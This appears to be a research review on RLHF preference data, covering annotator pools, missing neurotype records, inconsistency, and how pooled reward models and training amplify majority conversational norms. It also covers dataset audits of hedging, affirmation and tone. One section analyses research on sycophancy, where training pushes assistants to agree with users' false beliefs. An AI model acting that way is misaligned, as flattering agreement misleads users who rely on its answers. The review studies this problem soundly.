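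Zhang and colleagues collected a larger dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of replies, so researchers can compare different people's choices on the same question.

PRISM and Community Alignment are research datasets, so their diversity is weak evidence about the annotator pools behind commercial assistants. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, cites an analysis that found major developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Outsiders can't tell whether the pools behind current assistants resemble the ones in the table.

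### How selection narrows a pool

OpenAI tested whether candidates ranked replies and flagged sensitive text as its own researchers did, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement on each, and whether they could write good replies to delicate messages. Ouyang and colleagues explain that OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group. It instead asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about, and used the answers to assemble a team with broad coverage.

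A candidate who found the researchers' favored replies evasive or gushing would have been less likely to be hired. But there is little sign that the screening changed the results much. OpenAI hired another group from the same vendors without screening them, and these people preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened contractors did. They also agreed with each other slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 73% for the screened group.

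That comparison was too coarse to reveal differences in taste for conversational style. InstructGPT followed instructions far better than GPT-3, so two people with opposite tastes in hedging could easily both choose it. In a closer test, researchers divided the screened contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the groups they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. The contractors evidently shared most of their tastes, but they had all passed the same screening.

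Anthropic selected its MTurk workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting discussions would also judge replies better. When they later checked, the workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The method admitted people whose judgments differed from the researchers', but it may have selected for a conversational style. Someone who asks one plain question, gets an answer and then leaves would not have looked promising, however good their judgment.

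Annotators in both pools also worked from instructions, so their choices don't reflect only their own habits. In its longer guidance, Anthropic told workers that the assistant should always be polite and friendly. In one example from that guidance, a user wanted to introduce a new dog to a cat. A reply that called the pets cute and asked for more detail was marked down as friendly but indirect. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations defined helpfulness partly as answering the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it." An annotator who followed this rule would penalize a literal answer to "Can you delete the old drafts?" even if they liked literal answers.

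Instructions still leave much to annotators' judgment. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compared annotators' choices in HH-RLHF with explicit principles for judging replies. They concluded that annotators had too much discretion when principles conflicted or didn't settle the choice, and often used it arbitrarily. Their framework covers which principles annotators prioritize, but not whether those priorities differ by background.

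A dataset can exclude some annotators' judgments after collecting them. For the open dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), outside vendors recruited and managed the annotators, and three to five of them scored each pair of replies. The final label is the average of the three scores that agree most, rounded to a whole number. If three of five annotators favor a softened reply and two favor a blunt one, the label can leave out the scores of those two.

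### Missing records of neurotype

The published survey results for InstructGPT and HH-RLHF have no category for autism. Anthropic asked about disability, and one of the 143 respondents reported a "cognitive difficulty." This is not a count of autistic annotators, because many autistic people would not describe themselves that way and the description also fits many people who are not autistic. The basic demographics that Kirk and colleagues list for PRISM include age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and command of English, but not neurotype.

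Another dataset may record neurotype, and collecting it is clearly feasible. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes a study, led by an autistic researcher, in which six people labeled anti-autistic speech. It reports that four of the six were neurodivergent, a broader category that includes autistic people. But they were identifying hostile language, not choosing between an assistant's replies, so their labels don't show how direct or literal they would like an assistant to be.

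General surveys of crowdworkers offer little help in identifying who annotated a particular preference dataset. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) summarizes early studies in which most MTurk workers lived in the United States or India and were young and highly educated. But developers choose a few workers by their own criteria, so their annotators may differ from MTurk workers as a whole.

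A small annotator pool may also include no autistic people. If 2% of the people a developer might hire are autistic, a random group of 28 would have a 57% chance of including none, and a group of 40 would have a 45% chance. A pool of 1,500 would include about 30, enough to look for large differences in taste but too few to say much about variety among autistic people. These figures assume that recruitment is unrelated to neurotype. Selecting people for how they converse could reduce the number of autistic annotators, while flexible online work might attract more.

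An anonymous survey that asked about autism would show how many annotators are autistic, but not how they judged replies. Anthropic kept its survey separate from workers' identities, so nobody can match a worker's answers to their choices. PRISM links each rating to a participant's pseudonymous profile, and a similar dataset that asked about neurotype could show whether autistic annotators choose blunt replies more often. Until someone collects such data, the idea that preference data favors non-autistic norms is an inference from experiments on human conversation. A low number of autistic annotators would make that idea more plausible but would not prove it, because they might mostly make the same choices as everyone else.

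### How well background predicts a judgment

Kirk and colleagues cite half a dozen earlier studies as evidence that annotators' social backgrounds affect their labels. Most research of this kind deals with offensive or harmful content. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) uses four datasets on such subjects and notes that few datasets in the field include annotators' demographics. It draws partly on POPQUORN, a dataset Pei and Jurgens released in 2023 that covers judgments of politeness as well as offensiveness. Politeness is much closer to conversational norms. People may disagree about whether a joke is offensive because of their politics or experience of prejudice, and still agree about how much praise to put before a criticism.

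PRISM covers a wider range of conversation. Kirk and colleagues tested whether background predicted what people talked about. After they controlled for the type of conversation, 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. But people of many backgrounds raised most of the same subjects. When the researchers grouped very similar opening messages, 84% of the groups were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them.

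Preferences among the models also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants, a small Llama model seven places lower among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher among those in Africa. However, a small change in taste, or in who was picked, could move a model several places, because the top ten models had fairly similar scores when the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random.

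Participants from the same country differed substantially in their preferences. In the US sample, when the most popular model appeared beside three others, it was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Knowing only that an annotator is American is therefore not enough to predict confidently which reply they will choose.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the five countries in Community Alignment. Participants chose among replies to everyday requests, some of which the researchers had written to express traditional or secular values, or to prioritize security or self-expression. In every country, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but a substantial share leaned toward each combination of values, so a national average can hide substantial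 differences among people. The survey covered values rather than manner, so it does not show that people within a country vary as much in how much they like directness.

At least one recent study, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), found no demographic pattern. Ten people judged each scenario by choosing the preferable of two actions, one that expressed a particular behavioral trait and one that went against it. Across about 23,000 judgments, people chose the action that expressed the trait at a consistent rate in every demographic group the researchers recorded. This is closer to a test of norms than a study of offensive language is, although choosing how to act is different from choosing how to phrase a reply.

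Recruitment can also create an apparent effect of background. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model many times on different portions of PRISM and Community Alignment. They compared how well it predicted each choice with and without that choice in the training data, then looked for features that explained the results. Facts about the annotators helped only modestly in PRISM. They mattered more in Community Alignment, mainly because the model was much worse at predicting choices it hadn't been trained on when the annotator had no education beyond secondary school.

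Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between the less-educated annotators and the rest in command of English or in the topics they discussed. The clearest difference was that nearly all the less-educated annotators had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which Zhang and colleagues had set up to reach such people. Anything else that changed between the waves could have produced the result, so it may not reflect distinctive tastes among less-educated people. A developer that recruited autistic annotators through a special campaign and compared them with its usual workers would face the same problem.

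Weak effects also need careful interpretation, because people can only express a preference between the replies they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model writes only secular replies, the data won't show the difference. In their tests, 60–80% of sets of four replies contained none that expressed traditional values or none that put security first. Similarly, if both comments on a cover letter are gentle, the data won't show that some annotators would have preferred a blunt one. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room for long reassurance or repeated hedging.

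Most of this evidence suggests that the usual demographic categories only weakly predict what an individual annotator will choose. The same may not be true of neurotype, because clinicians diagnose autism partly from differences in communication, whereas age and gender are not defined by how people talk. But autistic people vary a great deal, so even a real average difference might predict individual choices poorly.

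### Annotators who disagree with themselves

All these comparisons assume that a choice reflects a preference the annotator would still have the next day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often untrue. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not really hold, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

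Some PRISM participants scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Among 683 such pairs of ratings, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the message, the reply and the model were identical, and found an average gap of 35 points. One participant scored the same friendly response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person probably had no real preference, and that in another 14 the person had formed one on the spot. These labels are interpretations, since the researchers could not observe what the participants were thinking.

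The paper also reports that a typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. The 20% figure is safer to use because the 56% figure may be inflated. PRISM participants scored up to four different replies to each opening message, so if the count matched messages but not replies, it would include ordinary differences in reply quality as inconsistency.

The researchers next asked whether inconsistency changes the final labels. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which about 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and gave each annotator an inconsistency score for each theme:

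inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected from the same number of that annotator's ratings picked at random

An inconsistency score near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do in general, while a low score means the annotator rates requests on the same theme similarly. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the others did, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

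Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per request and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority label for 18.6% of requests. In their appendix, 17 labels changed from the full-pool result when only the more consistent annotators voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. If the 18.6% combines these two counts, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed only about 11% of labels. That would still be a lot of reversals from a data-quality decision that most developers would regard as routine.

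It is less clear that the filtered labels are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. A theme can include both mild and dangerous requests, so someone who judges each case on its merits will give more varied ratings than someone who considers the whole subject off limits. Careful distinctions could therefore be scored as instability, which would also help explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter. The evidence from identical exchanges does not have this weakness, because nobody has a principled reason to score the same greeting at both 10 and 100.

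Background did little to predict who would be inconsistent. In a model of 97 PluriHarms annotators, being female was associated with a score 0.04 higher and being White with a score 0.03 lower, on a scale where the typical value was a little under 1. Neither effect was statistically significant by the usual standard. Of the variation left after the model accounted for background, about half came from differences between themes and only about a tenth from stable differences between people. A developer could not remove much of the inconsistency by hiring from different groups.

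Unstable answers tend to hide differences between groups. Suppose 70% of autistic annotators and 40% of non-autistic annotators prefer the blunt comment on the cover letter. If half the answers in each group are effectively coin flips, the data will show 60% and 45%. The real gap of 30 points shrinks to 15, and a study would need roughly four times as many annotators to detect it. A finding of no difference may therefore mean only that many people had no settled view on the question.

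Unstable answers can also create a difference where none exists. If 70% of both groups prefer the blunt comment, but one group guesses on 20% of questions and the other on 60%, the data will show 66% and 58%. This probably explains little about the groups in PluriHarms, which were about equally inconsistent. Ruling it out for autistic and non-autistic annotators would require asking both groups the same questions more than once.

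Repeating questions would not catch every problem. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently and still disagree about most replies. The researchers regard this as a fault in the question and would fix it with clearer instructions. For a study of conversational norms, though, this disagreement may be the most important result. If autistic annotators reliably took "helpful" to mean clear and others reliably took it to mean kind, instructions imposing one meaning would remove the difference from the data without changing what either group wants from an assistant.

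## What pooling judgments does to a minority's norms

Suppose autistic annotators choose the blunt comment on the cover letter more often than non-autistic annotators and make up a small share of the pool. The developer trains one reward model on everyone's choices, then uses its scores to train one assistant. If we assume a size for the minority and a strength for its preference, we can calculate how often that assistant would soften its comments.

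### One reward for everyone

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two replies' rewards into the chance that a person chooses one over the other. If the gap is reply A's reward minus reply B's, then

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−gap))

This is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, the gap equals the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning. To train a reward model, a developer adjusts the rewards until the formula's predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

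The formula is a plausible account of how one person chooses. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that if an annotator follows it, a large enough set of their choices reveals how strongly they prefer each reply relative to the others. Applying the formula to a whole pool also requires assuming that all annotators share the same rewards and differ only by chance. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "preference homogeneity assumption" and proves that when people follow the formula with different rewards, a single set of rewards generally can't reproduce their pooled choices. The exception is when there are only two replies, because some gap between their rewards will fit any pooled rate.

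Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made each choice. The input does include the user's message, so the reward model can learn to prefer a blunt reply when a user writes "be blunt." Pooling causes trouble when people want different replies and nothing in their messages shows it.

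### A minority of one in twenty

In a hypothetical pool, 95% of annotators choose the softened comment 70% of the time, and the other 5% choose it 10% of the time. The pooled rate is (0.95 × 0.70) + (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.67, so the learned gap is ln(0.67 ÷ 0.33), or about 0.71 in favor of the softened comment. The majority alone would give a gap of 0.85, and the minority alone would give −2.2. Including the minority shrinks the majority's gap by about a sixth.

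A stronger preference among the minority would barely change this. Even if they never chose the softened comment, the pooled rate would fall only to 66.5%, because each choice shows which reply someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant trained on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the few who need it.

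The pooled choices favor the blunt comment only if the minority exceeds a third of the pool. If the developer could instead measure each group's reward gap and average the two, weighted by group size, the blunt comment would win once the minority passed about 28%, assuming a unit of reward means the same to both groups. In that case, a minority of 30% would lose the pooled count even though the blunt comment had the higher average reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices, however many the developer collects.

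Majority voting before training makes the minority's position worse. If a developer drew five annotators at random from this pool for each comparison and kept only the majority's choice, the softened comment would win 80% of the labels, and the learned gap would nearly double, to 1.36.

Real reward models don't always recover the pooled rate this accurately. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate, for 150 pairs of replies, how many people in ten would prefer each one. The predictions of a widely used open reward model correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the message had one correct answer, but only at 0.57 when it had several, though the test was small. A request for comments on a cover letter clearly belongs to the second kind.

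### How training enlarges the lean

When a developer trains the assistant on these rewards, a penalty usually keeps its replies close to those of the starting model. If *b* is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is

odds of the softened comment after training = odds before training × exp(gap ÷ *b*)

The invented pool's gap of 0.71 corresponds to odds of about 2 to 1. A penalty of 0.5 squares those odds, and a penalty of 0.1 raises them to the tenth power. The table shows the results for a starting model that is equally likely to give either comment.

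| Minority's share of the pool | Pooled choices of the softened comment | Learned gap | Softened comments after training, *b* = 0.5 | Softened comments after training, *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 | 84% | 99.98% |
| 5% | 67% | 0.71 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 58% | 0.32 | 66% | 96% |
| 30% | 52% | 0.08 | 54% | 69% |
| 40% | 46% | −0.16 | 42% | 17% |

At *b* = 0.1, adding a 5% minority to the pool changes fewer than one comment in a thousand. Training also removes most of the variety within the majority, whose members chose the blunt comment 30% of the time. In the last row, the smaller group's preference is strong enough to tip the pooled choices toward the blunt comment, against the larger group's preference.

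Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this result for both RLHF and DPO in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They report that developers typically set *b* between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that at 0.1, a pool split 80 to 20 would produce an assistant that gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

The starting model's lean also affects the result. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trained assistant matches the pool's proportions only if *b* is 1 and the starting model has no lean. If the starting model already softened 90% of its comments, training with *b* = 1 on the invented pool would raise that to 95%, well above the pool's 67%. A perfectly accurate reward model would not fix this, because the distortion comes from the training step.

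The formula behind the 99.9% figure describes perfect training on unlimited data, so the figure is not a forecast for any real assistant. Developers often stop training early. Xiao and colleagues note that this reduces the distortion but can't eliminate it, because training is still heading toward a distorted target. The result also depends on the ratio of the gap to *b*, so rescaling the rewards changes it, just as changing the penalty does.

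Amplification can also be useful. If annotators disagree only because some were tired or made mistakes, an assistant that nearly always gives the majority's choice filters out those errors. Slocum and colleagues suggest this as one reason their method, which can preserve the pool's proportions, worked best when they preserved them only partly. The method splits the penalty in two, so a developer can separately control how varied the replies are and how close they stay to the starting model.

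Matching the pool's proportions would help the minority but serve the majority less well. Suppose users have the same tastes as the annotators. An assistant that always softens its comments gives 70% of the majority and 10% of the minority the comment they would have chosen. One that softens 67% of its comments at random does so for 57% and 36%. Many blunt comments then go to people who dislike them, and the minority still usually gets softened ones. Doing better for both groups requires some information about the user, which is the purpose of annotator-specific reward models.

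### A theorem about sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), gives an exact condition for when training on feedback makes an assistant agree more with users' false beliefs. For a message that expresses such a belief, let *A* be 1 if a reply agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, and let *r* be the reply's reward. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(*A*, exp(*r* ÷ *b*)) ÷ average of exp(*r* ÷ *b*)

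Agreement increases exactly when Cov(*A*, exp(*r* ÷ *b*)) > 0, which means the average of exp(*r* ÷ *b*) is higher among the agreeing replies than among the correcting ones. The covariance measures how much two quantities rise together. Both the covariance and the average use the replies the starting model would write.

The exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so a kind of reply can become rarer under weak training but more common under strong training. Suppose every correcting reply has a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing replies have a reward of 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, have a reward of 2.5. Agreeing replies have the lower average reward, and training with *b* = 1 makes them rarer. Stronger training, with *b* = 0.5, gives the charming replies so much weight that agreement becomes more common.

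When training is weak, agreement increases if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this difference in reward to the annotators' choices. Let *P* be the chance that annotators choose a particular agreeing reply over a particular correcting one. If their choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing replies have the higher average reward exactly when the average of ln(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) over all such pairs is above zero.

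The average can be below zero even when the agreeing reply wins more often. If annotators choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the near-total rejection in that pair outweighs the nine mild preferences for agreement.

To see how often rewards favor agreement, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of messages containing a user's mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score for roughly 30–40% of messages. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each message and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies increased, agreement became more common on messages where agreeing replies had scored higher and less common on the others. Training on feedback therefore pushes toward agreement only on some messages,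 and the rewards predict which ones.

The theorem applies to any measurable feature of a reply, including softness. If *A* marks softened comments instead of agreeing ones, the results are the same 80% and 99.9% as before. But developers can call agreement an error when it endorses a false belief, and they have no such standard for softness. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing replies to keep agreement from rising above the starting model's level. A developer who did the same for softness would be treating the starting model's level of softness as correct.

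They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote a message also judges the replies, because that person may share the mistake. The same arrangement could be better for studying conversational norms, because people know how they want the assistant to speak to them but have to guess what a stranger would want.

### When a norm comes in degrees

A comment on a cover letter can fall anywhere between blunt and gushing. When replies vary by degree like this and the majority and minority are closer in size, pooling their judgments can produce a compromise that neither group wants.

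Dumoulin and colleagues illustrate the effect of pooling with two simulated annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. For each comparison, the simulation picks an annotator at random, with a 60% chance of picking the hot-coffee drinker, and records which of two cups they prefer but not who made the choice. A model fitted to these choices as if they came from one person learns to serve lukewarm coffee.

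The researchers found the same effect with a language model and two simulated annotators, one preferring sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other sentences of 30 to 50. After training on their mixed choices, the model often wrote medium-length sentences. When the researchers replaced the pair with one simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, the model learned to write both lengths. The medium-length sentences therefore came from treating two annotators as one, not from the preferences having two separate peaks.

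An example from Shirali and colleagues shows how a compromise can win. It uses three equally large groups and three lengths of summary.

| Group | Reward for short | Reward for medium | Reward for long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, while medium ones average 1. But the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons with either of the others under the Bradley-Terry formula, so the pooled reward model ranks it first. If the first two groups gave medium summaries a reward of 3, this compromise would deserve to win. Anonymous choices between two replies can't show whether people like a compromise or merely tolerate it.

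Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that here ranks each reply by its average chance of beating the alternatives. A reply's rank therefore depends on which alternatives the developer includes. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, two groups have different favorites among three replies, and raising the third reply's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which favorite wins. They also tested 1,519 questions from Pew surveys and found that changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 of them, and the top answer for 136. A developer could thus change which norm wins by generating more replies of a particular kind, even with the same annotators.

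Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward as belonging to a "mythical user" and calculate how badly an assistant trained for that user could serve real ones. They divide the highest possible average satisfaction by the average a training method achieves, then find the worst ratio across all populations. The result depends on how closely people's choices track their satisfaction. If someone with the strongest possible preference chooses the better reply 99.3% of the time, and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about 2.5. Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in pairwise votes, achieves that limit. RLHF and DPO can do far worse, and under some ways of pairing replies their worst-case ratio has no upper limit. These worst-case results rule out a guarantee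 but give little information about a typical pool.

### Different pools behind the same rate

The cover letter calculations all assume particular groups. A developer with anonymous choices sees only the 67%, which many different pools could produce. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that a developer can learn only the pooled rate from such data, not why people disagreed. The table applies the paper's results to four invented pools that each choose the softened comment 67% of the time.

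| Pool | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, gives different answers | Annotators who would pick "no preference" if they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% choose the softened comment 70% of the time, and 5% choose it 10% of the time | 44% | 41% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses it 67% of the time | 44% | 44% | 0% |
| 67% always choose it, and 33% never do | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 34% always choose it, and 66% have no preference and pick at random | 44% | 33% | 66% |

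These pools call for different responses. In the second, a developer could reasonably treat the disagreement as noise. In the third, two groups want opposite things, so an assistant with fixed manners will always disappoint one of them. In the fourth, most people would be content with either comment. Because all four pools produce the same anonymous data, a developer cannot determine from that data which response is right.

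Asking the same annotators twice would be enough to tell these four pools apart. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between the first two percentages in each row measures how much annotators stably differ from one another. But other pools can give the same answers to repeated questions and still differ in how many people are indifferent. Offering a "no preference" option measures indifference directly, so a developer generally needs both repeated questions and that option.

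A small minority would still be hard to detect. The difference in the first row is only 3.4 percentage points, so a study would need about 1,600 repeated judgments of this one pair of comments to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even that figure assumes that annotators judge the pair afresh the second time instead of remembering their first answer.

Repeating questions would show that some annotators consistently differ from the others, but not whether those annotators are autistic. Audits of existing datasets have measured disagreement over style, but the 70% and 10% in the worked example are still assumptions. If autistic annotators actually chose the softened comment 60% of the time, both groups would favor it, and an assistant that nearly always softened its comments would give each group what it chose more often.

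## Audits of what preference datasets reward

The cover letter calculations relied on an assumption about how often annotators choose the softened comment. Researchers audit preference datasets to learn what annotators prefer. They describe how the replies in each pair differ, then check which differences predict the choices. The main audits suggest that annotators dislike replies that express doubt instead of answering. Preferences about informality, encouragement and criticism often conflict between datasets.

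### From pairs of replies to named features

Most earlier audits started from a list of qualities researchers expected to matter, such as politeness or humor. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a three-step method that identifies the qualities from the data instead.

1. An embedding model turns each reply into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one reply's numbers from the other's and train a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the result from a few ingredients. The network learns 32 of these ingredients, or features, for each dataset and uses about four of them for any one pair.
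2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and puts the difference into words, such as "uses emojis." Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the two sets of results match better than chance.
3. The researchers test whether the feature predicts annotators' choices when length is held constant.

For the third step they fit this formula to the recorded choices:

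chance that an annotator chooses reply A = logistic(α + β*z* + γ*d*)

Here *z* is how much more of the feature reply A has than reply B, *d* is the difference in their word counts, and the logistic function is the one in the Bradley-Terry model. The other three numbers are estimated from the data. If β is positive, annotators tend to choose the reply with more of the feature even when both replies are equally long. Adjusting for length matters because annotators often favor longer replies, and softening a comment usually adds words.

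Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate. A change of −14 points means that the reply with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other reply about 57%. That preference is modest, but training can amplify it. Under the formula for ideal training, with a penalty of 0.1 and a starting model that writes both kinds of reply equally often, a model trained on a 57% preference would write the favored kind 94% of the time.

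The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features improved on guessing about two-thirds as much as a trained reward model did. The figure was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so most of what guided HH-RLHF's annotators is missing from its list of features. The researchers also checked the features against explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. About 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one feature active in the pair of responses, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

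The method finds correlations, and a feature's name can suggest the wrong reason for a choice. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a reply's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that the rejected replies raised sustainability where it was irrelevant. One user had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected reply recommended renting or buying secondhand. The annotators probably objected to the irrelevance. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, including in replies to people who ask about it.

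### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences (the ways its paired replies differ) from its expressed preferences (the differences that predict annotators' choices). For example, if both replies comment gently on a cover letter, directness is not a measurable preference.

How well a preference dataset shows people's tastes in conversational manner depends on where its replies come from. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differ in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's replies came from one model that the researchers had told to write four answers expressing diverse values. Those replies differ in what they recommend but are fairly uniform in style. PRISM is therefore better for studying which conversational manner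 people prefer, although Community Alignment has the better sample of countries.

None of the seven lists of features includes literalness, but this is not evidence that annotators are indifferent to it. Replies may seldom differ in literalness, and it would also be hard to detect with this method because the researchers gave the network only the replies, not the user's messages. For example, "Yes, I can delete files in this folder" is too literal as a response to "Can you delete the old drafts?" but ordinary as a response to "What are you able to do here?"

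The table gives the results closest to the habits in this report's opening example. The Reddit data differs from the rest because people wrote the replies as forum comments and other users voted on them.

| Habit | How the reply differed from its rival | Dataset | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Hedging | Expressed uncertainty instead of answering | PRISM | −10 |
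| Hedging | Used cautious, noncommittal framing | Chatbot Arena | −21 |
| Hedging | Gave a definitive, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 |
| Hedging | Asserted definitive opinions | PRISM | −8 |
| Asking | Gave advice instead of asking a clarifying question | HH-RLHF | +7 |
| Asking | Asked a follow-up question | PRISM | −5 |
| Asking | Asked no follow-up questions | Reddit | −9 |
| Affirmation | Framed things optimistically, without social critique | Community Alignment | +12 |
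| Affirmation | Offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | Reddit | +10 |
| Affirmation | Offered general emotional support instead of advice | PRISM | +7 |
| Affirmation | Expressed affirmation or good wishes | HH-RLHF | 0 |
| Tone | Used informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 |
| Tone | Kept a neutral, formal tone and avoided partisan language | PRISM | +9 |

The smallest changes deserve little weight. Outside Community Alignment, only half the features listed for these datasets predicted choices reliably.

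### Hedging

Annotators for HH-RLHF, PRISM and Chatbot Arena all tended to reject the more doubtful reply. But the features used to measure doubt combine expressing it with failing to answer. Someone who rejects "It's hard to say which draft matters" might be happy with "I think the March draft may have a section the final version lacks", which hedges but still tells the user which draft to check. On Chatbot Arena, the dislike of caution may also be partly a dislike of refusals. Refusing lowered a reply's win rate by 31 points, often because the rival reply supplied the unsafe content a user wanted.

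PRISM's participants disliked both doubt and definitive opinions, and they marked replies down by 14 points for declining to give any opinion on a controversial subject. They were discussing topics such as abortion and religion, where a reply can be informative without taking a side. Their choices suggest that they preferred balanced answers to confident ones.

Counting specific words avoids confusing hedges with non-answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four datasets, including HH-RLHF, for "weakeners" such as "I'm not sure, maybe" and "strengtheners" such as "I'm certain." Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. Annotators thus showed a mild dislike of expressed doubt but no preference for expressed certainty. These percentages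 are not adjusted for length or accuracy, so the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. One of the four datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so its choices may not all come from people.

The same researchers found that models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more weakeners than strengtheners before preference training, and more strengtheners than weakeners after it. This is consistent with the idea that training amplifies a small bias, although the models also changed in other ways.

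Zhou and colleagues also tested how people read such phrases. They showed 25 people in the United States the opening words of an AI system's answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on answers with strengtheners about 90% of the time, and on plain statements almost as often. They chose to look up answers with weakeners about 90% of the time. Participants were divided on phrases that fell between strengtheners and weakeners.

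Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found an apparently opposite result for requests for personal advice. In *Social Sycophancy*, they collected 1,404 such requests from three preference datasets, two-thirds of them from PRISM. A language model labeled each reply for "indirect language," meaning hedging, deference and suggestions in place of commands. Preferred replies used significantly more of it than rejected ones.

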